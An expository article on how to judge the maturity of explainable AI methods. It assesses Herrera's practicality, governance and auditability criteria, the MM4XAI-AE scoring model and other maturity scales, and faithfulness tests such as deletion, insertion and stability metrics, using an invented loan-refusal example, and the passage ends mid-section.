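# Measuring the maturity of explainable AI: practicality, governance and auditability

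## What it means for an explanation method to be mature

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to give people reasons for what an AI model does. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and usually one of its outputs, and returns something a person can read, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered, a rule, or a similar case with a different result. The field is older than deep learning, but it grew quickly once banks and hospitals began to use models too large for anyone to understand by inspecting them. There are now many methods but no agreed way to tell when one is ready to use in decisions that affect people. In 2024 Francisco Herrera, a computer scientist at the University of Granada, proposed judging this readiness, or maturity, by practicality, governance and auditability.

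In an invented example, a bank's model gives each loan applicant a repayment score between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.60, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. It turns down an applicant who scores 0.42. The bank's explanation software assigns −0.12 to her debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income), −0.09 to a missed payment and +0.03 to her income. Adding these numbers to the average gives her score (0.60 − 0.12 − 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.42).

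Before relying on these numbers, the bank would need to know more than that they add up. It would need to know whether the debt ratio really lowered the score by that much inside the model, and whether a second run would give the same figures. It would want evidence that loan officers make better decisions with the list. It would also have to find out whether the list satisfies the law on refusals, who is accountable when it is wrong, and whether a supervisor could recompute it a year later, when the bank may have replaced the model.

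### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The bank could have avoided some of these questions by choosing a model that people can read. Herrera (2024), in *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, counts rule systems and decision trees with few variables as readable. Neural networks and boosting (which combines many small models into one) are "black boxes" and need a post-hoc explanation, meaning one computed for a finished model that is not itself readable. In a small decision tree, the path from the application to the refusal is the explanation, so nobody has to check whether the explanation matches what the model did. Most of the maturity problem arises because a post-hoc explanation is a separate computation that can be wrong about the model.

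A readable model is a realistic option for a lender. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2024) observe in their manifesto, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, that financial data mostly come as tables or time series, where traditional techniques such as decision trees are common. Some scholars argue that a black box adds only marginal accuracy on such data. Others dispute this, so a bank would have to test the claim on its own data.

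Longo and colleagues also distinguish local from global explanations, which they regard as one of the few distinctions the field agrees on. A local explanation concerns a single output, like the three numbers above. A global explanation concerns the model as a whole, for instance how strongly the debt ratio counts across all applicants. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) states that local explanations help people question or correct individual cases but cannot verify that the system is consistent. This limit matters to a bank because an explanation of this refusal could be correct even if the model treats a nearly identical applicant quite differently.

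### How three common methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. LIME doesn't need access to the inside of the model. But the copies are altered at random, so two runs on the same application can produce different coefficients. *A Maturity Model for Practical Explainability in Artificial Intelligence-Based Applications* (Muñoz-Ordóñez, Cobos and colleagues, 2025) lists this instability as the usual criticism of LIME.

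SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the payout is the gap between the applicant's score and the average, −0.18. Suppose first that nothing is known about her, so that the best guess is 0.60. Now reveal her inputs one at a time and note how far each one moves the expected score. The size of each step depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders, of which three inputs have six. In symbols, the share of input $i$ among $n$ inputs is

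$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over the orders, $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of inputs revealed before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The shares always add up to the gap, and the loan example's numbers are of this kind. The number of orders explodes as inputs multiply, so software often has to approximate. Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues describe SHAP as steadier than LIME but computationally expensive.

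LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the output. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For the applicant, this might be a lower debt ratio, with which the model returns 0.50. The software searches for such changes near the original input. There are usually several, and somebody has to decide which count as small and which a person could make.

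The attribution for the missed payment measures the applicant's distance from the average applicant, who may have missed a payment too, and it averages over orders in which the model is given more or fewer of her other inputs. Adding back the 0.09 for the missed payment gives 0.51, just above the approval threshold, but this is not a counterfactual score, and her actual score with a clean record could be higher or lower. The only way to find out whether a clean record would have got her the loan is to run the model on the changed application.

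Even a correct attribution needs interpretation. Longo and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a 20-year-old a "young adult", with an attribution map that highlights the teeth. The map does not show whether the cue was white teeth or a smile. Different methods also do not reliably agree on the same model. *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* criticises applied work in healthcare and education for relying on a single explainer, although researchers have found systematic disagreement between explainers.

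### The criticisms that led to the proposal

Herrera developed his criteria from other people's criticisms of the field. In "Dear XAI community, we need to talk!" (2023), Freiesleben and König objected that researchers keep proposing techniques that serve no clear purpose and support them with intuitive-looking heatmaps. As Herrera reports their argument, auditing a model, debugging it and contesting its decision are different goals that need different techniques, and a technique should be abandoned if nobody can show that it helps its intended audience. They also criticised benchmarks. An image classifier can be scored against correct labels, but explanations usually have no list of correct answers, and a benchmark without one can end up promoting whatever property its designers chose to optimise.

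Weber and three co-authors added in "XAI is in trouble" (2024) that evaluation is limited and inconsistent, since none of the several proposals for how to do it has been broadly adopted. They also found too little evidence for the common claim that explanations promote trust. Herrera partly concedes this but maintains, without testing the claim, that explanations are crucial to trust in settings such as healthcare and finance.

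One philosopher he discusses, John Zerilli (2022), defends the field's approach as broadly right. Zerilli accepts that explanations are often readable without being faithful to how a network computes its predictions, but he thinks a "satisficing" explanation, one good enough for assessing the decision's credentials, will do unless something deeper is urgent. Somebody would still have to decide what is good enough when the bank refuses a loan.

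The complaint about evaluation recurs in later work. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), of Lexsi Labs, call current evaluation metrics fragmented and prone to manipulation. The need for standardised metrics was also a key theme at the Dagstuhl seminar that Stumpf, Teso and Daly summarise in *Explainability in Focus*.

### Practicality, governance, auditability

The proposal takes up less than a page of the 2024 paper. Herrera never quite defines practicality, but he notes that tools are making explanation more practical, points to many studies in healthcare and finance, and says that a methodology for wide practical use is still missing. He defines governance as the frameworks, processes, rules and standards that keep AI systems safe, ethical and aligned with society's values, and auditability as the ability to assess and verify a system's algorithms, models, data and design processes. Both definitions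 apply to AI systems in general, with explanation contributing to governance and auditability.

To judge an explanation method, the three criteria must be applied to the explanations themselves. Practicality is how well the method works and helps its users under real conditions. Governance covers the rules, standards and responsibilities that the method must meet. Auditability is how far someone other than the operator can check the explanations and use them to check the model. The bank's questions fit fairly easily under these headings. Repeated runs and better decisions by loan officers fall under practicality, the law on refusals and the person answerable fall under governance, and the supervisor's recomputation falls under auditability.

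The 2024 paper provides no metrics, levels or thresholds for measuring the three criteria, and no rule for judging a method that does well on one and badly on another. For example, a short sentence about the debt ratio may suit a loan officer with ten minutes per file but give an auditor almost nothing to verify. Herrera acknowledges the gap in his closing remarks, which call for a closer examination of metrics, including their pros and cons and how they could advance all three criteria. He also lists, among the topics he left out, the risk that explanations make people follow an AI system even when it is wrong.

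A longer paper that followed, *Reflections and attentiveness on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Herrera, 2025), presents practicality, auditability and AI governance as a framework for evaluating the maturity of XAI, and also discusses how doctors and AI systems work together. Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues, with Herrera as a co-author, call this framework the PAG-XAI index, after its initials. They describe it as a high-level conceptual guide and offer their own maturity model, MM4XAI-AE, to turn its ideals into scores. In slides for a later talk, *Not Just a Trend*, Herrera still lists methodologies for evaluating the maturity of XAI among the field's needs. The three criteria are therefore best used as headings for organizing evidence that has to come from elsewhere.

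### Who the explanation is for

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez, Herrera and colleagues (2019) define an AI system as explainable if it gives a particular audience reasons or details that make "its functioning clear or easy to understand". Under this definition, anyone who calls a method explainable, or mature, has to say for whom.

The four people involved in the refused loan need different things. The loan officer has to decide whether to override the score in this case. If she knows that the missed payment was a clerical error, it helps her to see that the model counted it heavily, provided she sees this while the file is still open.

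The applicant may want to know what to change before she applies again, or she may want to contest the refusal, and the same software needs different settings for each aim. In an example Herrera takes from Freiesleben and König, a counterfactual meant to guide a new application should leave out age, since nobody can become younger, but one meant to support a complaint should include it, because she may want to challenge a refusal based on age.

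A developer looks for faults in the model and cares about patterns across many cases. Longo and colleagues recount the classic example, an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark common in the horse pictures. The regulator wants to know whether the bank treats applicants consistently and keeps records that somebody else can check. Even a good explanation of one refusal is weak evidence of either. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) includes credit scoring that could deny loans among the high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act, so a lender in Europe should expect the regulator to read its explanations.

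Herrera also cites a list of six audiences: developer, designer, owner, user, regulator and society. The loan applicant has no clear place on it, because the user of the bank's model is the loan officer and "society" is too broad a term for one applicant. Herrera does mention the person affected when he asks whether "understand" means the same to everybody, but a bank working from the list could easily forget her.

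Another weakness of the definition is that a false reason can meet its requirement to be clear or easy to understand. "Its functioning" presumably implies that the reasons should be true of the model, but the wording doesn't require a test. Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model computes, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Measuring faithfulness requires tests on the model, whereas asking readers whether they found the explanation clear only measures something close to plausibility.

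### Method, system, organisation

"Mature" can describe three things, and writers do not always say which they mean. The first is a method, such as SHAP, which researchers can test on many models without involving a bank.

The second is a deployed system, here the bank's model with SHAP attached, running on this month's applications. A good method can be part of a poor system. *X-SYS (2026)*, a design for interactive explanation software, criticises most existing toolkits for delivering static outputs, with no persistent record of state and no consistency across sessions. It also notes that the amount of computation explanation methods need varies by orders of magnitude, so a method that works in the laboratory may be too slow for an officer to use at her desk. *TRACE (2026)*, a framework for monitoring explanations in production, includes a comparison that rates SHAP as reproducible in explaining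 individual predictions but lacking system-level governance measures and tracking over time. The comparison favours TRACE, so it is more useful as a list of what a running system needs than as a ranking.

The third object is an organisation. Solaimani and Long, in *Beyond the black box*, build a maturity framework for how financial institutions handle explicability (the paper's term for explainability as a principle of ethical AI). Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues grade AI applications instead, so their model applies at the system level.

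Herrera's criteria also apply at different levels. Practicality can be tested partly on the method, though whether the method helps loan officers depends on the screen they use and the time they have. Auditability needs a system that keeps the model version, the input and the settings of each explanation. Without these records, nobody can reproduce the −0.12 later, however good SHAP is. Governance depends mostly on the organisation. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues define it as the policies, practices and processes by which organisations manage AI. A bank that buys well-tested explanation software therefore gets part of the practicality it needs, but has to build most of the auditability and governance itself.

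## Maturity levels and scores

A maturity model is a scale of levels, with indicators that determine which level a system or organisation has reached. The idea comes from the software industry, where companies use such scales to grade and improve how they develop programs. Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues adapted the step-by-step logic of one of them, Capability Maturity Model Integration, to explanations. Their model, MM4XAI-AE, is the obvious source of numbers to go with Herrera's criteria.

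It is less clear what the numbers are meant to cover. In the introduction, the authors limit the model to the practical side of explainability, but they later claim that its highest level "fully reflects" practicality, auditability and governance.

### How MM4XAI-AE produces a score

An assessor grades an AI application, such as the bank's loan model together with its explanation software, by marking each of the maturity model's 23 indicators as met (1) or not met (0).

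| Level | What the indicators ask for | Indicators | Points each | Score band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operational | a suitable model, an end-to-end platform, reused code, three performance metrics | 4 | 2.5 | 0 to under 10 |
| 2, justified | reasons for the task, data cleaning, feature selection, tuning, deployment | 12 | 1.67 | 10 to under 30 |
| 3, formalized | a purpose for the interpretation, a local or global scope, a method that suits the data | 3 | 10 | 30 to under 60 |
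| 4, managed | a search for bias, an ethical assessment, an explanation toolkit, explanations for non-experts | 4 | 10 | 60 to 100 |

The authors allot 10, 20, 30 and 40 points to the four levels and divide each allotment equally among that level's indicators. If $I_k$ is the mark for indicator $k$, the Explainability Maturity Score is

$$\mathrm{EMS} = 2.5\sum_{k=1}^{4} I_k + 1.67\sum_{k=5}^{16} I_k + 10\sum_{k=17}^{23} I_k$$

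Indicators at higher levels are meant to count for more, but they don't always. Twelve indicators share the 20 points of level 2, so each counts for less than an indicator at level 1. An indicator at level 3 counts as much as one at level 4.

One published case is a predictive maintenance system that learns from 10,000 records to predict when a machine is likely to fail. It meets three of the four indicators at level 1 (7.5 points), nine of the twelve at level 2 (15.03), all three at level 3 (30) and two of the four at level 4 (20). Its total of 72.53 puts it at level 4, "managed", the top grade. It reaches this grade despite missing six indicators, including the search for bias in the data, the ethical assessment and deployment, as the graders found no evidence that anyone had put the system into service.

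### The thirteen test cases

To validate the model, Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues applied it to thirteen published applications, from forest fire prediction to the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. They could not reach the developers, so four AI experts graded each application using only the text of its paper. Four applications were rated level 4, two level 3, five level 2 and two level 1. All thirteen totals follow from the marks in the results table.

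The authors report no figure for agreement between graders, so it is unclear whether a different expert would have given the same marks. Each expert worked independently on "the assigned articles", which doesn't make clear whether any article had two graders. The authors concede that a more rigorous application would need several evaluators to corroborate each score.

Six of the thirteen applications would change level if a single yes-or-no judgement changed. The antifouling and timber studies score 10.84 each, and either would fall to level 1 if it lost one mark. The tuberculosis and herbal plant classifiers score 9.17 each, and either would rise to level 2 if it gained one. A study of pregnancy termination scores 68.36 and would drop out of level 4 if a grader withdrew any of its 10-point marks. The sixth is the amphibian study, discussed below.

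Some of those judgements are in doubt because the paper's text does not always match its table. In the text, the tuberculosis detector meets the indicator for reused code, but it has a zero for that indicator in the table. Changing the table to match the text would raise the detector's score from 9.17 to 11.67 and move it from level 1 to level 2. An intrusion detection system meets two level-4 indicators in the text but not in the table. With those two, it would meet all 23 indicators and score 100.04, slightly above the scale's maximum because the weight for level 2 is rounded up. A retinal imaging system gets credit for deployment only in the text, but adding that credit to the table would not change its level.

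The authors also describe a trend over time, with the average level peaking at 4.00 in 2021. However, their list of applications has no entry for 2021, and its two entries for 2020, at levels 4 and 2, average 3.00, not the 2.67 they report. They warn against generalising from the trend, and it is probably best to ignore it.

Even perfect grading would not have shown that the score measures explainability. The stated purpose of the exercise was to find out whether all four levels would appear among the thirteen papers, and they did. But almost any scale with four wide bands would pass that test if the papers were varied enough. Validating the score would require comparing it with something independent, such as whether people understand the level-4 systems better than the level-2 ones, and nobody in the study did this.

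The authors point out that some scores may be too low because developers may have done things they didn't report in their papers. Other scores may be too high, since a paper can describe an explanation tool that works badly or that no user ever opens.

### What the arithmetic allows

A system that meets all four indicators of level 1 and nothing else scores 10, which is already in the band for level 2. The same thing happens at the other boundaries. Meeting everything in levels 1 and 2 gives 30 points and the grade "formalized", and meeting everything in levels 1 to 3 gives 60 points and the grade "managed". The authors write of applications that "achieved" level 4, so they don't treat the bands as names for the level a team is still working towards.

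The amphibian study shows how a system could be graded "formalized" without using any interpretability techniques. Its developers used satellite images and geographic data to predict where amphibian species live. They score 28.37 because they meet all of the first fifteen indicators, which cover sound model building, and none of those for interpretation. If they had also met the sixteenth, which asks for deployment in a form that users can work with, they would have scored 30.04 and reached the "formalized" grade. According to the authors, this is the level for applications that use interpretability techniques systematically.

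Suppose a bank prepares its data carefully and decides that it wants local explanations of a black-box loan model that uses tabular data. It puts the model into service and runs SHAP on every refusal. The bank then meets the first nineteen indicators and scores 60.04, so it may call its explanations "managed", although it meets none of the four indicators that are supposed to distinguish that level.

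Points for some indicators can also make up for others that an application doesn't meet. The levels in the paper's tables are cumulative, with each level's list beginning with all the indicators of the level below, but the total score doesn't enforce this. Any six of the seven 10-point indicators add up to 60, so an application could reach level 4 without meeting any of the other sixteen, including the one on whether the model suits the task.

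If a system had to meet every indicator of a level and of all lower levels to claim that level, ten of the thirteen applications would, based on the marks in the table, not reach even level 1. The amphibian study would be at level 1, the intrusion detection and Alzheimer's systems would be at level 3, and none would reach level 4.

That result is harsh and partly absurd. Predictive maintenance would fail level 1 because its developers did not use an end-to-end platform such as Weka, software that lets people build a model through menus. Yet the authors say that these platforms hide the inner workings of a model and can restrict transparency. It is odd to award points for using one, and even odder to require it for every higher level, because a cumulative rule depends on the quality of its compulsory indicators.

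The scoring of readable models is also a problem. The forest fire system uses a decision tree, which the graders noted was simple. The tree scores 15.85, which is lower than one would expect on a scale of explainability if it is small enough to read. It gets no points for interpretation, although the relevant indicator lists creating a readable model as a legitimate purpose. The graders did give it a mark under an indicator for a structured process leading from "white box" to "black box" models, but it is hard to see why a move in that direction should count in favour of explainability.

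### What the indicators leave out

Sixteen of the 23 indicators describe ordinary good practice in building a model, such as handling missing data and tuning, and barely address explanations. The three indicators at level 3 record choices a developer makes before anyone has looked at an explanation: its purpose, whether it is local or global, and which method fits the data. Two of the level-4 indicators name software packages, so a team can partly meet them by installing the right tool.

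None of the 23 indicators tests faithfulness. If a bug in the bank's software attached each applicant's attributions to the next applicant's file, every refusal would come with a false reason, but the bank's maturity score would stay the same. In their review of earlier work, Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues describe a test that removes the features an explanation ranks as important and measures how much the model's performance drops, but no indicator requires it.

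The indicators address the users of explanations slightly better. The last one asks for explanations that are "accessible and intuitive" for non-experts. But a grader can award it after reading a paper, as happened with predictive maintenance, without anyone trying the explanations on a non-expert. No indicator requires someone outside the developing team to check an explanation, either. These gaps make it difficult to accept the claim that the top level fully reflects auditability.

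The authors plan to add some of what is missing, but they do not list faithfulness among the additions. They suggest indicators for how useful end users find the explanations, how the explanations influence decisions, and whether they meet the legal standards of the field. They also want to interview development teams and add a third component to guide organisations from one level to the next.

### Other scales

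Solaimani and Long built their framework for financial institutions as a grid. The rows are transparency, interpretability and accountability, and the columns are four maturity levels: repeatable, defined, managed and optimised. They adapted these levels from a privacy maturity model for accountants. A firm identifies its level in each row separately, and the framework does not combine the results into a total score.

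The grid places developers who rely on post-hoc tools and basic analysis in the lowest column. To move up, a firm needs formal roles, procedures for redress when an outcome is unjust, and eventually external audits and public registries of algorithms. Running SHAP earns up to 30 points in MM4XAI-AE, but it barely raises a firm's position in this grid unless the firm also changes how it governs the model. This difference matters for the bank. One engineer interviewed said that any organisation that uses AI can apply SHAP or LIME, which supports the grid's ranking.

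Solaimani and Long tested the grid by interviewing sixteen experts, for an average of about 45 minutes each, and then kept, moved or added items. They concluded that the highest level is desirable but not necessary for every firm, because the right level depends on how much risk a firm's AI creates. This is more sensible than making the highest level everyone's goal, since a tool that sorts a bank's incoming mail, for example, doesn't need an ethics committee.

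However, they did not use the grid to grade any firm, so there are no results to recompute. Many cells are also too vague for two assessors to agree on. For example, it is unclear what evidence would settle whether a bank has integrated transparency "into strategic goals". One interviewee said that the challenge is how to measure interpretability, and suggested a mixture of qualitative and quantitative measures that only a multidisciplinary team could draw up. The authors also acknowledge that the experts came from four Western countries.

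Readiness levels are an older kind of scale that measures how close a technology is to working in the field. NASA introduced technology readiness levels, which run in nine steps from the observation of basic principles to a system proven in operation. They suit AI imperfectly. According to *RAIL* (2026), which presents a program that automatically estimates an AI application's readiness, AI systems depend on their data and can degrade unpredictably after deployment even if they did well in the laboratory. Several groups have therefore revised the scale. The European Commission's AI Watch initiative reinterpreted the nine levels for AI, another version adds gates between the levels, and others split readiness into dimensions such as data quality and data legality.

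Technology readiness levels barely cover the people who use the technology. Human readiness levels, which American standards bodies published in 2021, assess those people's readiness in nine parallel steps, and the US Department of Defense is adopting them. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts these levels to AI by giving each one a technical and a social exit criterion. A system must meet both before it moves up, so even a system with an accurate model cannot advance if staff misunderstand it.

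One example for the human scale is a model that ranks maintenance jobs from failure records. To pass level 4, the developers must train the model to a set standard and watch maintenance staff prioritise jobs with an early prototype. At level 7, the staff use the finished system in live operation. At level 9, the operator keeps monitoring how people and model perform together and audits the model's decisions from time to time. In MM4XAI-AE, the predictive maintenance system reached the top level without any of this. On the human scale, it could not have moved past level 3 until maintenance workers had tried it.

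The human scale also has weaknesses, which Yalim and Handley acknowledge. Social criteria such as "appropriate interpretability" have no standard metric, so assessors must use their judgement, much as the graders did for MM4XAI-AE. The work requires AI engineers and human factors specialists in parallel, which smaller organisations may not be able to afford. Every significant update of the model should trigger a new assessment, but nobody has settled what counts as significant. The maintenance example illustrates the method but does not test it, and there is still no evidence that the levels reduce human error.

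### Adding up or setting a minimum

Much of the trouble with MM4XAI-AE comes from adding up scores for unlike things. Suppose two lenders are rated from 0 to 100 on each of Herrera's criteria. The first scores 90 for practicality, 90 for governance and 15 for auditability, because it keeps no record of which model version produced which explanation. The second scores 60 on all three. The first lender has the higher total, 195 to 180, but if a supervisor asked it to reproduce a refusal from last year, it couldn't, and its high scores elsewhere wouldn't help. With a minimum of 50 on each criterion, only the second lender would pass.

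Other recent scales combine a total score with conditions that a high total cannot override. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), a rubric for work that people produce with the help of AI, scores seven dimensions from 0 to 4 and counts 23 to 28 points as a strong result. Work with full marks on six dimensions and zero on the seventh would still score 24. The rubric therefore also requires a separate gate condition for full compliance.

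*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) applies its condition before any scoring. A method can earn points towards a legal provision only if it produces the kind of explanation the provision calls for. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a model's expected output changes with one input across the whole dataset. It describes the model in general, so it would earn no points towards a provision on explaining individual decisions, however well it did otherwise. This seems better than scoring every method first and relying on low totals to rule out the unsuitable ones.

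*AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, reports a score alongside two profiles, one for how capable the agent is and one for how strong the evidence is. It also reports upper and lower bounds and any ratings that assessors dispute, and it uses the lower bound as the headline score when confidence is low. This would be useful for the tuberculosis detector, whose published marks put its score somewhere between 9.17 and 11.67, with one mark in dispute. A reader who sees only "9.17, level 1" cannot know that.

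There is still a good case for simple sums, which take little effort. Four people graded thirteen systems without meeting a developer or opening any source code, whereas a single pass through the human readiness levels requires repeated tests with users. A hospital can also use the scores to compare several diagnostic tools at a glance, and a team can use the list of unmet indicators to decide what to do next. The amphibian researchers, for example, could see from their list that they had built a careful model but had not yet tried to explain it.

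These advantages are real but smaller than they look. The guidance comes from the list of marks, which a profile also contains. Comparisons are fair only between systems that could earn the same points. An image classifier, for example, usually has no categorical variables to encode, so it loses a mark that a loan model can get easily. The strongest advantage is that scoring takes little effort, which is especially useful for a first look at many systems.

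Minimums also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose the thresholds, and a system that improves from 10 to 45 on a criterion gets no credit if the minimum is 50. Measurement error also does more damage than in a sum, where errors in different directions partly cancel out. If a sound system has a 10% chance of failing each of three tests by bad luck, and the errors are independent, it has a $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$ chance of failing at least one. So a minimum makes sense only for criteria that are indispensable and can be measured fairly reliably. The end-to-end platform illustrates the problems with setting minimums for other criteria.

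For a team that wants to follow its own progress, a sum is probably good enough. For the bank's decision to show explanations to loan officers and applicants, a profile with a few minimums is better, because a serious failure on one criterion can make the explanations useless or harmful whatever the other ratings are. One of the minimums would have to concern faithfulness. To apply it, the bank would need to know how closely figures like the −0.12 for the debt ratio match what its model computes, which none of the scales above would measure.

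## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Suppose the bank's refusal letter is clear, satisfies the law and comes with complete records, but it gives the debt ratio as the reason when the model's decision depended mainly on the missed payment. The applicant might spend a year paying off debt and be refused again, and the bank's records would contain the wrong reason. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested before the other qualities. Stumpf and colleagues likewise say researchers should check that an explanation is technically sound before running user studies.

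A reader cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it matches the model. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Han and colleagues in which domain experts tended to trust explanations that matched what they already knew. A loan officer who expects debt to matter will be convinced by an explanation that lists debt first, whether or not the model used it. Image researchers had a similar problem because they often compared an explanation's heatmap with boxes that people had drawn around the object. *RISE* (2018) argues that this comparison cannot show what caused the model's decision. For the horse classifier, a heatmap highlighting the horse would have scored well and one highlighting the watermark badly, even though the classifier relied on the watermark.

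### Resetting inputs and watching the score

*RISE* introduced two tests, deletion and insertion, that rerun the model on altered inputs. Deletion replaces the input ranked most important with a neutral value, reruns the model, then replaces the next one as well, and so on. If the ranking is faithful, the model's confidence in its original answer should drop sharply early on. Insertion starts with every input blank and restores the most important ones first, so confidence should rise early.

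The score is the area under the resulting curve. If $x^{(s)}$ is the input after $s$ of its $n$ values have been reset, and $g$ is the model's confidence in its original answer, then

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\frac{g(x^{(s)})+g(x^{(s+1)})}{2}$$

and lower is better. Insertion uses the same sum, with only the top $s$ inputs present, and higher is better.

In the loan example, setting the applicant's debt ratio to the average raises her score from 0.42 to 0.53. Doing the same to her income lowers the score to 0.40. Both changes fit the bank's list, in which debt counts against her and income counts for her. A second explanation method might rank income first, then debt, then the missed payment. The table shows her score as the software resets her inputs in each order, with invented figures for the later steps. Since the model's answer was a refusal, $g$ is one minus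 the score.

| Order of resetting | Start | One reset | Two reset | All reset | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, missed payment, income | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Income, debt ratio, missed payment | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The first ranking does better, because resetting income first moved the score in the wrong direction. However, the formula uses only the order of the inputs. A list with −0.17 for debt, −0.02 for the missed payment and +0.01 for income has the same order, also adds up to −0.18, and gets the same deletion score. So the bank cannot use deletion to check whether −0.12 is the right number.

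A metric called Faithfulness Correlation gets closer. The software resets random groups of inputs, adds up the attributions in each group, and correlates these sums with the changes in the score:

$$\mathrm{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{S\ \mathrm{reset}})\right)$$

Suppose that resetting only the missed payment gives a score of 0.49. For the three single resets, the attributions are −0.12, −0.09 and +0.03, and the corresponding score differences are −0.11, −0.07 and +0.02, which gives a correlation of 0.99. The distorted list has a correlation of 0.83. But correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution in the original list would still give 0.99.

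The small gap between −0.12 and −0.11 is not necessarily an error either, because SHAP averages an input's effect over the different orders in which inputs can be added, while the reset changes one input and leaves all her others the same.

Deletion and insertion can also favour different explanation methods. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compares seven methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. XRAI ranked second on insertion, with a score of 0.40, but worst on deletion, with 0.086. *TimeREISE* (2022) describes opposite results for the two metrics on time series.

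*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that a heatmap concentrated on a few spots scores better on deletion because the test then removes the decisive parts of a picture quickly, while a more diffuse map scores better on insertion because it brings in more of the secondary information. If that is right, each score depends partly on how concentrated the heatmap is.

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first few pixels largely determine both scores. In its insertion results, a random baseline scored higher than two established explanation methods, Occlusion and Gradient×Input, in three of four comparisons for each. Either these methods often rank pixels worse than chance does, or insertion measures something besides faithfulness.

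Studies can report the same metric but calculate it differently. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) reports that most studies using the insertion and deletion metrics insert or delete all the pixels, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. The paper also describes a way to train models to do well on both metrics. A good score from such a model is weaker evidence than usual that the explanation matches the model, because its developers trained it to score well.

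### Inputs the model has never seen

Resetting inputs creates applicants who do not exist. If one applicant in five has missed one payment and the rest have missed none, the average is 0.2 missed payments, a value that appears in no training record. Covering parts of a photograph with grey patches creates the same problem. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its output on them can be erratic, and part of a jump in the score may come from the input being unusual.

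To stay close to the real case, *Making Sense of Dependence* and *Look at the Variance!* both prefer deletion to insertion, since deletion starts from the actual picture and insertion from an artificial one. This helps only with the early steps, because deletion also ends at a blank picture.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, "Remove and Retrain" (ROAR). They retrain the model without the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much worse it gets. Because the new model is trained with those inputs missing, their absence no longer makes the test data different from the training data. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use explanation methods on models they have no access to.

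Retraining also means the test evaluates a new model instead of the one being explained. If income and the debt ratio carry overlapping information, a model retrained without the debt ratio can recover most of its accuracy from income. The debt ratio would then look unimportant, even if the bank's actual model relied on it heavily.

The bank could instead replace the debt ratio with the values of real applicants who otherwise resemble this one, and average the results. This avoids impossible values, but the answer will depend on which applicants the bank counts as similar. The replacement matters for images too. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) cites three earlier studies which found that faithfulness metrics may rank explanation methods differently when the replacement changes, for instance from random pixels to black ones.

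### Small changes and repeated runs

Stability tests compare the explanations of nearly identical inputs. One common measure, the Local Lipschitz Estimate, is the largest change in the explanation $\Phi$ per unit of change $\delta$ in the input:

$$\mathrm{LLE} = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x+\delta)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Max-Sensitivity, a similar measure, is the largest change in the explanation divided by the size of the input. Software usually estimates both measures by trying many small random changes to the input.

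Suppose the bank scales all inputs to run from 0 to 1 and raises the applicant's debt ratio by 0.02. Her score stays at 0.42, but the attribution for debt goes from −0.12 to −0.07 and the one for the missed payment from −0.09 to −0.14. The explanation has moved by $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2}\approx 0.071$, about 3.5 times as far as the input. The main reason in the letter has also changed, which matters more to her. If the bank uses LIME, it should also explain the unchanged application several times, because the random copies LIME generates can change the main reason too.

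Software that gave every applicant the same explanation would get a perfect stability score, even if the explanation were false. A faithful explanation can also be unstable. If the model treats applicants differently above a debt ratio of 40%, their explanations should change at that point. For this reason, Hedström and colleagues and Stumpf and colleagues both compare explanations only where the model's output stays about the same. Even then, faithful explanations can differ, because a decision tree can give two similar applicants the same score on different branches. Stumpf and colleagues also class stability as partly subjective, because people may have to decide which inputs and which explanations count as similar.

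### Scrambled models and known answers

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that needs no neutral value. They replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and compared the new heatmaps with the old. An explanation that hardly changes when the model has lost everything it learned cannot be describing what the model learned. Hedström and colleagues write the test as an average correlation over the $V$ layers of the network:

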